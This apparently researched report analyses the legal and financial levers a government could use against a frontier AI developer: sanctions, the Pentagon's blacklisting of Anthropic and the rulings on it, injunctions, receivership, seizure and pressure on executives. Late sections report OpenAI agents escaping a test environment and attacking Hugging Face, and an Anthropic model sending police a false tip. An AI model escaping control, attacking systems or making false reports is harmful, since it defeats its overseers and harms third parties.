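A developer needs a working bank account to pay its staff, its landlords and the cloud companies that run its chips. The US Treasury can freeze an account within hours, but it has few legal grounds for doing this to an American company. The government can more easily blacklist a company, which bars agencies or contractors from using its products, but the harm takes longer to appear. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026.

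### How a freeze works

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. It freezes a company's money by adding the company to a public list. Banks automatically compare their customers and payments with this list, and they must block any match at once and report it within ten business days. The company still owns the money, but nobody may move it without a license from OFAC. A bank that lets a payment through can face a penalty of twice the payment's value, even for an honest mistake, so banks usually block a doubtful payment and ask OFAC afterwards.

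If the order covered only the company's bank accounts, pending payments would fail the same day. The company would miss its first payday within about two weeks, because most American companies pay their staff every two weeks or twice a month. It would probably keep its computing longer, because cloud companies generally bill monthly, and Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, would have reason to extend it credit. The power would stay on too, since the landlord or cloud company usually pays the electricity bill.

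Full sanctions forbid Americans to supply a listed company with goods or services, even if it can pay. If Anthropic were listed, Amazon would have to cut off its access to Amazon's chips that day, before any employee had missed a paycheck, unless OFAC gave suppliers time to wind down their dealings. OFAC often allows a few weeks, but it doesn't have to.

### How long the money would last

A company under a bank freeze can keep going for:

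weeks = cash it can still reach ÷ weekly spending

Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, or $654 million a week, including $344 million for computing and infrastructure and $121 million for personnel. The table compares Anthropic, which held $131.7 billion at the end of June, with a hypothetical developer that spends as much but has only $8 billion. It assumes neither has any revenue.

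| What the government does | Anthropic | Cash-poor developer |
|---|---|---|
| Drives away all customers but leaves the accounts open | About 200 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Freezes 95% of the money | 10 weeks | 4 days |
| Freezes 99% of the money | 2 weeks | Less than a day |
| Freezes everything | Until the next bill | Until the next bill |

If 1% of Anthropic's money remained unfrozen, the company could cover all its expenses for two weeks, or only its staff costs for about 11 weeks.

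Keeping even 1% out of reach would be difficult. Foreign banks need American banks to handle dollar payments, so most of them obey US sanctions. The companies behind the main dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can freeze coins and do so when the authorities ask. A developer that expected trouble would do better to pay its suppliers in advance. If it had already paid for six months of computing, it could keep operating during a bank freeze, but not under full sanctions.

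### The legal routes

OFAC's powers mostly come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. OFAC may then block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

That interest can fall short of legal ownership. In 2001 OFAC froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, during an investigation into terrorist financing. A federal appeals court refused to lift the freeze in 2002 because foreigners stood to benefit from the money, although the charity, an American corporation, legally owned it. The Treasury could argue that foreign shareholders benefit from Anthropic's money in the same way. The argument is weak, because the charity existed largely to send money abroad, while a shareholder has no claim on any particular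 dollar in a company's account. If the argument succeeded, OFAC could freeze the assets of almost any large American company. The Supreme Court has also read IEEPA narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it did not authorize tariffs.

A company in San Francisco would have a further defense, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in 2011 that OFAC had violated the Constitution by freezing an Oregon charity's assets without a warrant. But if a developer had secretly sold its model to a hostile government, the foreign interest would be obvious and a judge would probably sign the warrant.

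Through forfeiture, the government can take property connected with a crime even if no foreigner has an interest in it. In a civil case, a judge can issue a warrant to seize an account if agents show probable cause that the money came from certain crimes or that someone used it for money laundering. Prosecutors don't have to charge anybody, though they must later prove their case. Criminal forfeiture follows a conviction, but a judge can freeze the property as soon as a grand jury has indicted its owner. In either case, prosecutors have to connect particular money with a crime, and most of Anthropic's money came from investors and customers. During a civil case, a legitimate business can ask for its money back if it could not function without the money.

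The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can claim a lien on everything a company owns if the company ignores a tax bill. Before taking money from the company's bank account, the IRS must normally give 30 days' notice and offer a hearing. It can act immediately if it finds that the money is about to disappear, but a court can review that finding within weeks. The IRS can collect only tax that the company owes, and federal law forbids the president from asking it to audit a particular taxpayer.

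### Canada's freeze in 2022

In 2022, Canada froze its own citizens' bank accounts without court orders. Early that year, truck drivers and other protesters opposed to Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On February 14 the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. The next day it ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the blockades. The rules protected banks from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The police gave the banks names, but the banks also had to search their own records.

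Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so protesters' spouses who had stayed at home also lost access to their money. The order contained no procedure for getting an account unfrozen. Police cleared the protesters from Ottawa within days, and the government ended the emergency on February 23.

The judge who led a public inquiry reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency. In January 2024, the Federal Court ruled instead that the declaration was unreasonable and that the freeze amounted to an unconstitutional search, because banks had to hand over customers' financial information without proper safeguards. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in January 2026.

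Canada's freeze on the protesters' accounts lasted about a week, and the first court ruling against it came nearly two years later. A government that only needs to stop a company for a week may accept the risk of losing in court long afterwards. The Canadian case is a weaker guide to what would happen to a large company. The protesters had little money and few lawyers, while Anthropic could have a motion before a judge the same day. Its accounts also hold more than 20,000 times as much money, so its landlords, lenders and cloud suppliers would have reason to support it in court.

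### How service providers react to sanctions

Since February 2025, the United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, mainly because the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. By the end of 2025, the United States had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors.

The ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email and his British bank accounts, the Associated Press reported in May 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia canceled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. European banks also turned him away, although no European law required them to.

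None of these companies needed a separate order about Khan or Guillou. Every supplier checks the list, and most stop dealing with anyone on it because one customer's business is not worth the legal risk. Anthropic would be a much more valuable customer, so its suppliers might ask OFAC for a license instead of dropping it. But they couldn't keep serving it while they waited for an answer.

The court itself has kept working, and it has prepared to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. The switch takes months but is possible, whereas an AI developer has no comparable substitute for hundreds of thousands of chips in American data centers.

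### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon did not freeze Anthropic's money. It went after the company's customers, following a disagreement about two restrictions in a contract.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon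 did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic could enforce the bans only through the contract, since it had no technical way to stop the military from breaking them.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept by 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

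At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power and from the marketplaces that brought in nearly half its revenue. The effect would have been much like full sanctions, but without a declared emergency or a foreign interest.

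The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3 and Anthropic received the next day, was narrower. It rested on two laws, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It kept Claude out of the Pentagon's sensitive systems and contractors' work on them. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had already begun dropping Claude. Yet on March 4 Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo set out the Pentagon's reasons for the designation, had emailed Amodei about new contract language and written that "we are very close here".

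### The California rulings

Anthropic filed in two courts on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged everything else in a trial court in San Francisco.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). She thought the measures were meant to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order took effect on April 2. By then the government had backed away from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, so military contractors could buy from the company for work outside their military contracts, according to the law firm Kilpatrick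 Townsend.

Lin examined the government's evidence in the final judgment on August 27. Nearly all of it was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model after the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

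Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had not given it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to order every other agency to do the same.

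### The Washington rulings

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they considered it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

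The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that FASCSA covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has no remote off switch, but Katsas did not consider that decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

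The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaint. It held that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19 and considered Anthropic's reply before confirming the decision on June 3. The 180 days for removing Claude had run out by the time of the ruling.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She argued that the word therefore means deliberate subversion by deception, and that Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and becoming a national security threat.

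Henderson's warning matters for every AI developer that sells to the military. Katsas's point about new versions applies to any company that trains its own models, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any of them that insisted on a restriction. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, calls this a potentially coercive tool for government purchasing.

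### Why both rulings can stand

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors, in all their business | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
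| FASCSA designation | The Pentagon and contractors working on its systems | Upheld in September |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than FASCSA does. It requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while FASCSA covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" one. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks is hardly an adversary, but on Katsas's reading it does manipulate the model. He wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

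The courts are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Some of the difference arises because Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were much more openly hostile than the formal designation. But both designations relied on Michael's memo.

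Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed smaller panels' rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

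### What the blacklist did to Anthropic's revenue

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some contractors may well have stopped using Claude even where it was legal. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

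Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled to an annual rate of over $30 billion by early April, while the dispute was at its height. In November, with the FASCSA designation still in force, the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors evidently did not think the designation threatened the company's survival.

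This growth doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, because revenue might have grown faster without the blacklist. But Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could often resell a departing customer's capacity and lost less than a developer with idle chips would have.

The growth also doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived Hegseth's original ban. Lin's order blocked the ban after about five weeks, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept supplying the company throughout. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic would have had very few chips to serve its many willing customers.

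## Court injunctions, contempt, receivership and seizure of the company

A court order binds a company directly, whereas a blacklist works through its customers. A judge can order a developer to stop training a model, fine it if it disobeys, jail the people responsible and, as a last resort, appoint an outside receiver to run the company. The first order can come within a day, but good lawyers can often delay the harsher measures for months. Congress could also pass a law to take over a developer, though the government would have to pay for what it took.

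### The ladder of court orders

The table shows the usual American sequence, though a judge may skip steps in an emergency.

| Order | What the judge must find | Time to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Serious harm is likely before a full hearing | Hours to days; lasts about two weeks |
| Preliminary injunction | The plaintiff will probably win, and waiting for a trial would do more harm than the order | Weeks to months |
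| Permanent injunction | The plaintiff has proved its case | Often years |
| Contempt fine | The company disobeyed a clear order that it could have obeyed | Days to weeks after the breach |
| Jail for contempt | A particular person can obey and refuses to | Days to weeks after the breach |
| Monitor | The court needs someone inside to check that the company is obeying | Weeks to months |
| Receiver | Milder orders have failed, or the managers may waste or hide the company's property | Days in a fraud case, otherwise months |

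An injunction also binds anyone who knowingly helps the company break it. If a judge ordered Anthropic to stop a training run, Amazon could be in contempt for continuing to host it. US marshals can arrest people who defy a federal judge, and sheriffs do the same for state courts.

Jail for contempt is meant to force someone to act, so the prisoner can usually get out by obeying. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, stayed in jail for 14 years because he would not produce $2.5 million that a divorce court believed he had hidden.

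A monitor has much less power than a receiver. After a federal judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich as monitor to check its compliance program. He could interview staff and recommend changes, but Apple's managers kept running the business. At an AI developer, a monitor would need access to the logs of chip activity and help from engineers who could read them.

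Judges restrain governments too, as Judge Lin did when she struck down most of the measures against Anthropic.

### A fine that doubles every day

In early 2023 Twitter missed a deadline to give prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account. A federal judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000.

Suppose a judge imposed the same fine on Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, or $82 million a day, in April 2026.

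fine on day *n* = $50,000 × 2^(n − 1)

total after *n* days = $50,000 × (2^n − 1)

| Day | Fine that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 7 | $3.2 million | $6.35 million |
| 12 | $102 million | $205 million |
| 20 | $26.2 billion | $52.4 billion |
| 22 | $105 billion | $210 billion |

The daily fine would exceed a day of Anthropic's revenue on day 12, and the total would exceed a year's revenue on day 20. By day 22 the company would owe more than all the cash and short-term investments it held in June. A company with twice the revenue would reach the first two points only one day later.

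An appeals court would probably step in well before day 20. In 1988 a judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing order. The fine started at $100 and doubled daily, and the appeals court capped it at $1 million a day. The city council gave in as the fine approached that cap, but the same amount would be only about 1.2% of Anthropic's daily revenue. In 1994 the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a miners' union because fines that large, for breaking a complex order, required a criminal trial with a jury.

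California's state courts can impose only much smaller fines. A contempt fine there is generally limited to $1,000, and the state's Unfair Competition Law allows a further penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction. If a judge counted one violation a day, a year of defiance would cost up to about $2.2 million under that law. Anthropic earned that much in less than 40 minutes at its April rate. Counting each model or customer separately would raise the total.

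Jail is a stronger threat in California, but the possible length depends on whether the order forbids an act or requires one. A person who does something a judge has forbidden faces up to five days for each contempt, while a person who refuses to do something a judge has required can be jailed until they do it. A judge who wanted to put strong pressure on a chief executive would therefore order the executive to shut down a particular training run.

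When a company appeals in California, an order to take some new action generally goes on hold automatically, even though this is the kind of order that can bring a long jail term. An order to refrain from something stays in force unless a court suspends it.

### Putting an outsider in charge

In a receivership, a court appoints an outsider to take control of a company or its assets. Judges mostly use it for frauds, unpaid debts and neglected buildings. California's Unfair Competition Law expressly allows it, but no American judge has put a frontier developer into receivership.

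The closest comparison in scale is the takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion in home loans. On September 6, 2008, during the financial crisis, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed both in conservatorship, a similar arrangement meant to keep a company going. It acted under a law Congress had passed less than six weeks earlier and did not need a judge's approval.

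The agency took over all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It replaced both chief executives, stopped dividends and ended the companies' lobbying. But it was far too small to process millions of mortgages itself, so it left the daily work to the existing staff under new managers. It could not liquidate the companies as conservator, since that required a separate receivership. The conservatorships were still in place 17 years later.

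A receiver would find it easier to stop an AI developer than to keep it running. Amazon and the banks take instructions from whoever lawfully represents Anthropic, so a receiver could cancel a training run by telling Amazon to cut off the engineers' access, without having to find the weights or understand the research. To keep improving the model, a receiver would need the researchers' help, much as the housing agency needed mortgage staff. But frontier research has fewer written procedures that new employees can learn than mortgage companies do.

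### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one each had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want it to stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

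The second request would cover a company's internal use of AI, which most government orders do not. The company could still use its existing AI for other work, but could not let it run the project to build its successor. This would be difficult to enforce without a monitor, because engineers could claim to have directed research that the AI had planned. The first request would also be difficult to enforce, because the judge would have to decide how to measure whether one model is "more capable" than another.

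The nonprofits argue that five practices are unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites recent incidents, such as a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

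Those warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't show that building a more capable model breaks any existing law, which the plaintiffs have to prove. The nonprofits' best claim is probably public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health, safety or property.

The nonprofits also face two obstacles that a state would not. Private plaintiffs must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted in a different case in 2023. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must also normally guarantee to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Halting five of the world's largest AI developers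 for even a month could cost billions of dollars, far more than the four nonprofits could pay. They could avoid the guarantee by waiting for a final judgment, but that could take years.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of November 13.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days after the nonprofits did. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents escaping a test environment and attacking the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its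 agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta asks for less than the nonprofits do. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct he calls a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

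The state has a better chance than the nonprofits of getting an early order. It doesn't have to show that it lost money or guarantee to cover OpenAI's losses. If public prosecutors show that they will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The state's complaint also rests on an attack that has already happened, whereas much of the nonprofits' case is about future risks.

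Even so, the state has moved slowly compared with the Commerce Department's afternoon letter to Anthropic. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued about seven weeks later, complaining that OpenAI had answered with blog posts and redacted messages. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), published on November 23, mentions no ruling.

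An earlier California case shows how companies may avoid complying with an injunction. In May 2020 the state sued Uber and Lyft in the same court, under the same competition law, for treating drivers as contractors. The judge ordered them to stop in August. The companies threatened to shut down in California, and an appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. The appeals court upheld the order in October, but in November voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies, so they never had to reclassify their drivers under the injunction. The companies had spent heavily on the ballot campaign. Public nuisance cases can take even longer. California's suit over lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

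A request for an order may affect a company before any judge rules. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes how Florida asked a judge on September 28, 2026, to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. The request was still pending in mid-November. But according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would resume only with more safeguards. Florida's motion may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had its own safety reasons after the Hugging Face attack.

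### What the president can take

A president who doesn't want to wait for a court may turn to the Defense Production Act. The act lets officials decide which orders companies must fill first, demand information from them, and direct materials, services and facilities to national defense. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A person who willfully disobeys a valid order under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

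The Pentagon could probably use the priority power to get Claude ahead of other customers. It would have a weaker case for forcing Anthropic to train a version without its usual restrictions, because suppliers may generally turn down priority orders for products they don't supply. Anthropic could argue that an unrestricted Claude is a different product that doesn't exist yet.

The original act of 1950 also let the president requisition property needed for defense and included powers over wages, prices, credit and labor disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

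President Truman still had the requisition power when he seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952. A strike was about to stop production during the Korean War, and his lawyers considered the act's procedure too slow, so he relied on his general powers as president. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. On June 2 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he needed authority from Congress.

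The case is the main legal barrier to a president who wants to seize an AI developer by decree. But the government held the mills for 55 days before it lost. If the short run lasted only a few months, an unlawful seizure of that length could decide who controlled the most important period.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a narrower power. If a company refuses certain orders for articles or materials for the armed forces, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and operate it. Congress wrote the section with factories in mind, and courts have not decided whether a model counts as an "article". The data centers that would be Anthropic's most important "plants" belong to Amazon, SpaceX and other companies, which might be willing to fill the order themselves.

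Congress could settle these questions with a new law, as it did for the mortgage companies in 2008, but President Trump would have to agree on it with a Congress that Democrats retook in November 2026. The Cairo Review argues that outright nationalization is likely only after a crisis, because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property. It predicts that Washington will move in stages, first inspecting models, then approving some uses, and then tying developers to defense work. The government could also buy shares by agreement, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. In June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in AI developers.

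### Seizing control at a discount

The Constitution allows the government to take private property, including shares in a company, for public use if it pays "just compensation". The payment may come after the seizure, so the former owners could spend years arguing about the price while officials ran the business.

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government could take control of Anthropic for a surprisingly low price. In his example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could pay $200 million for all of them, or $102 million for 51% and still appoint the managers. Control is much more sharply separated from economic value at Anthropic. Its two special shares, one held by the founders' company and one by the trust, have no claim on its profits but together decide who sits on the board and the outcome of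 general shareholder votes. Porcaro suggests that the government could take just those two shares for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for when it went public.

Under this structure, the ordinary shares are a poor target, because even if the government took them all, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. Porcaro is also right that the other shareholders would struggle to claim they had lost something they were promised. Anthropic warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests, and because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh other goals against profit.

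The price of the two shares is harder to predict. Courts normally ask what the owner has lost, which helps the government because these shares pay nothing. But they also ask what a willing buyer would pay, and control of a leading AI developer is worth a great deal. Buyers of listed companies often pay 20 to 40% more than the market price to get control, and a 25% premium on $1.4 trillion would be $350 billion. The price could therefore be far above zero, although a court might reject this comparison because an ordinary buyer also gets the profits.

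Shareholders could also cite *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949). The army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War and offered to pay rent for the plant. The Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the loss of its customer base, because the government had in effect taken the business. If officials used the two shares to stop Anthropic from selling Claude, its investors could make a similar claim for the fall in the value of their own shares.

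The company's rules may pose a more basic difficulty. At many technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, founders' high-vote shares generally convert to ordinary shares when they change hands. If a similar rule applied to Anthropic's special shares, the government could pay for control and lose it as soon as it took the shares. Congress could override such a rule, but it would have to defend a law written to strip one company's founders of their votes.

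Porcaro admits that the approach is novel, that judges might distrust it and that engineers could leave. His idea is most plausible if the government wants to redirect Anthropic but let it keep selling its products. The government would then pay less than $1.4 trillion, mainly because it would be getting less, since the investors would keep their rights to the profits. If it wanted to shut Anthropic down or keep Claude for the military, a court could make it pay the full amount.

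### Whether a seized lab would still work

A government can't use share ownership or a court order to make researchers do their best work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a government could win full control and end up with a company that had fallen behind. Much of a lab's knowledge is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons that nobody fully understands. A few researchers make many of the important choices, and some are already so rich that money won't keep them. In California, employers generally can't stop them from joining a rival.

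jhallard imagines a government that forces Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals to do certain military work. Staff deliver the new version in twice the usual time. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and others spend their time taking over unfamiliar systems. Investors become nervous, so Anthropic has trouble paying for its computing and needs government support. The support brings security clearances and more paperwork, which slow it further. In the end the government controls a lab that its competitors have overtaken.

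The sequence is invented, but there is evidence for one part of the argument. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with enormous pay packages and had plenty of chips, yet by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American labs. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese officials have the same reason for caution, since a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computing power. The comparison with Meta is inexact because Meta was trying to assemble a team, while a government would start with one that already worked and need to persuade enough of its members to stay.

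The objection that researchers would leave is weaker if AI does most of the research. According to jhallard, better coding models already help labs build the next model faster. Superhuman AI would, by definition, do nearly all of the departing researchers' intellectual work better than they could, so a government that seized the weights, chips and software would have most of what it needed to replace them. It could also use the AI to explain old experiments and train new staff.

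Before that point, even a small human role could matter a lot. Suppose AI does nine of every ten steps in a research project, and the tenth needs a scientist to judge whether a result is real. If the only people who can do that leave, the project stalls or continues with mistakes that nobody catches. Officials would also need a way to check whether a model was following their instructions. A model trained to refuse certain military tasks might keep refusing them for its new owner, and changing that behavior would take more training.

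The objection matters less if the government only wants to stop the company. Officials can shut down a training run without the researchers' cooperation, and departures would slow the seized lab further. But the researchers could take what they knew to a rival, so officials who feared the technology itself would soon have to watch that company too.

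## Arrest, exit bans and pressure on executives

A government may not need to own an AI developer if it can coerce the few people who run it. Unlike a fine paid by the company, a prison sentence falls on the executive personally, so the threat of one would give Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic a reason to comply that their shareholders don't have. Executives also sign the instructions that banks and cloud companies follow, and some hold votes or passwords that few others have.

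Careful companies divide access to their most sensitive systems so that nobody can use or withhold it alone. Suppose any *k* of *n* keyholders can together unlock the model weights:

keyholders officials must win over to get in = k

keyholders officials must detain to lock the company out = n − k + 1

If any three of five keyholders can unlock the weights, officials must detain three to lock the company out and need the cooperation of three to get in. If any two can unlock them, officials must detain four to lock the company out but need only two to cooperate to get in. Unless the company adds keyholders, it can make one of these harder only by making the other easier.

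### From a summons to a trial

| Step | What a US prosecutor needs | What Chinese law or practice allows without a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | A grand jury subpoena, without a judge's approval or probable cause | Police can question a suspect for 12 hours, or 24 in a serious case |
| Passport surrender | Usually a charge, after which a judge can make it a condition of bail | Officials or employers can hold the passports of sensitive staff |
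| Exit ban | A court order against a particular person | Officials can stop anyone whose departure might endanger national security or interests |
| Detention without charge | A judge's warrant for an important witness who would probably ignore a subpoena | Police can hold a national security suspect for six months outside the normal jails |
| Arrest | Probable cause that the person committed a crime | Police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must approve a formal arrest |
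| Prosecution | A grand jury's indictment, then proof beyond reasonable doubt | Not possible without a charge |

An American executive can refuse to give answers that might be incriminating, unless prosecutors grant immunity. A company has no such right, so an employee who holds its records must hand them over. Courts disagree about whether a suspect can refuse to reveal a password.

The State Department can revoke the passport of anyone wanted on a federal felony warrant. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let it revoke the passport of a former CIA officer whose activities abroad threatened national security. Americans normally need a passport to leave the country, so revoking one works much like an exit ban.

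An arrest can happen within hours, but it may not keep an executive away from work for long. Prosecutors who want to hold someone until trial must persuade a judge that no bail conditions would make the person return to court or keep others safe. Rich defendants in fraud cases often go home within days.

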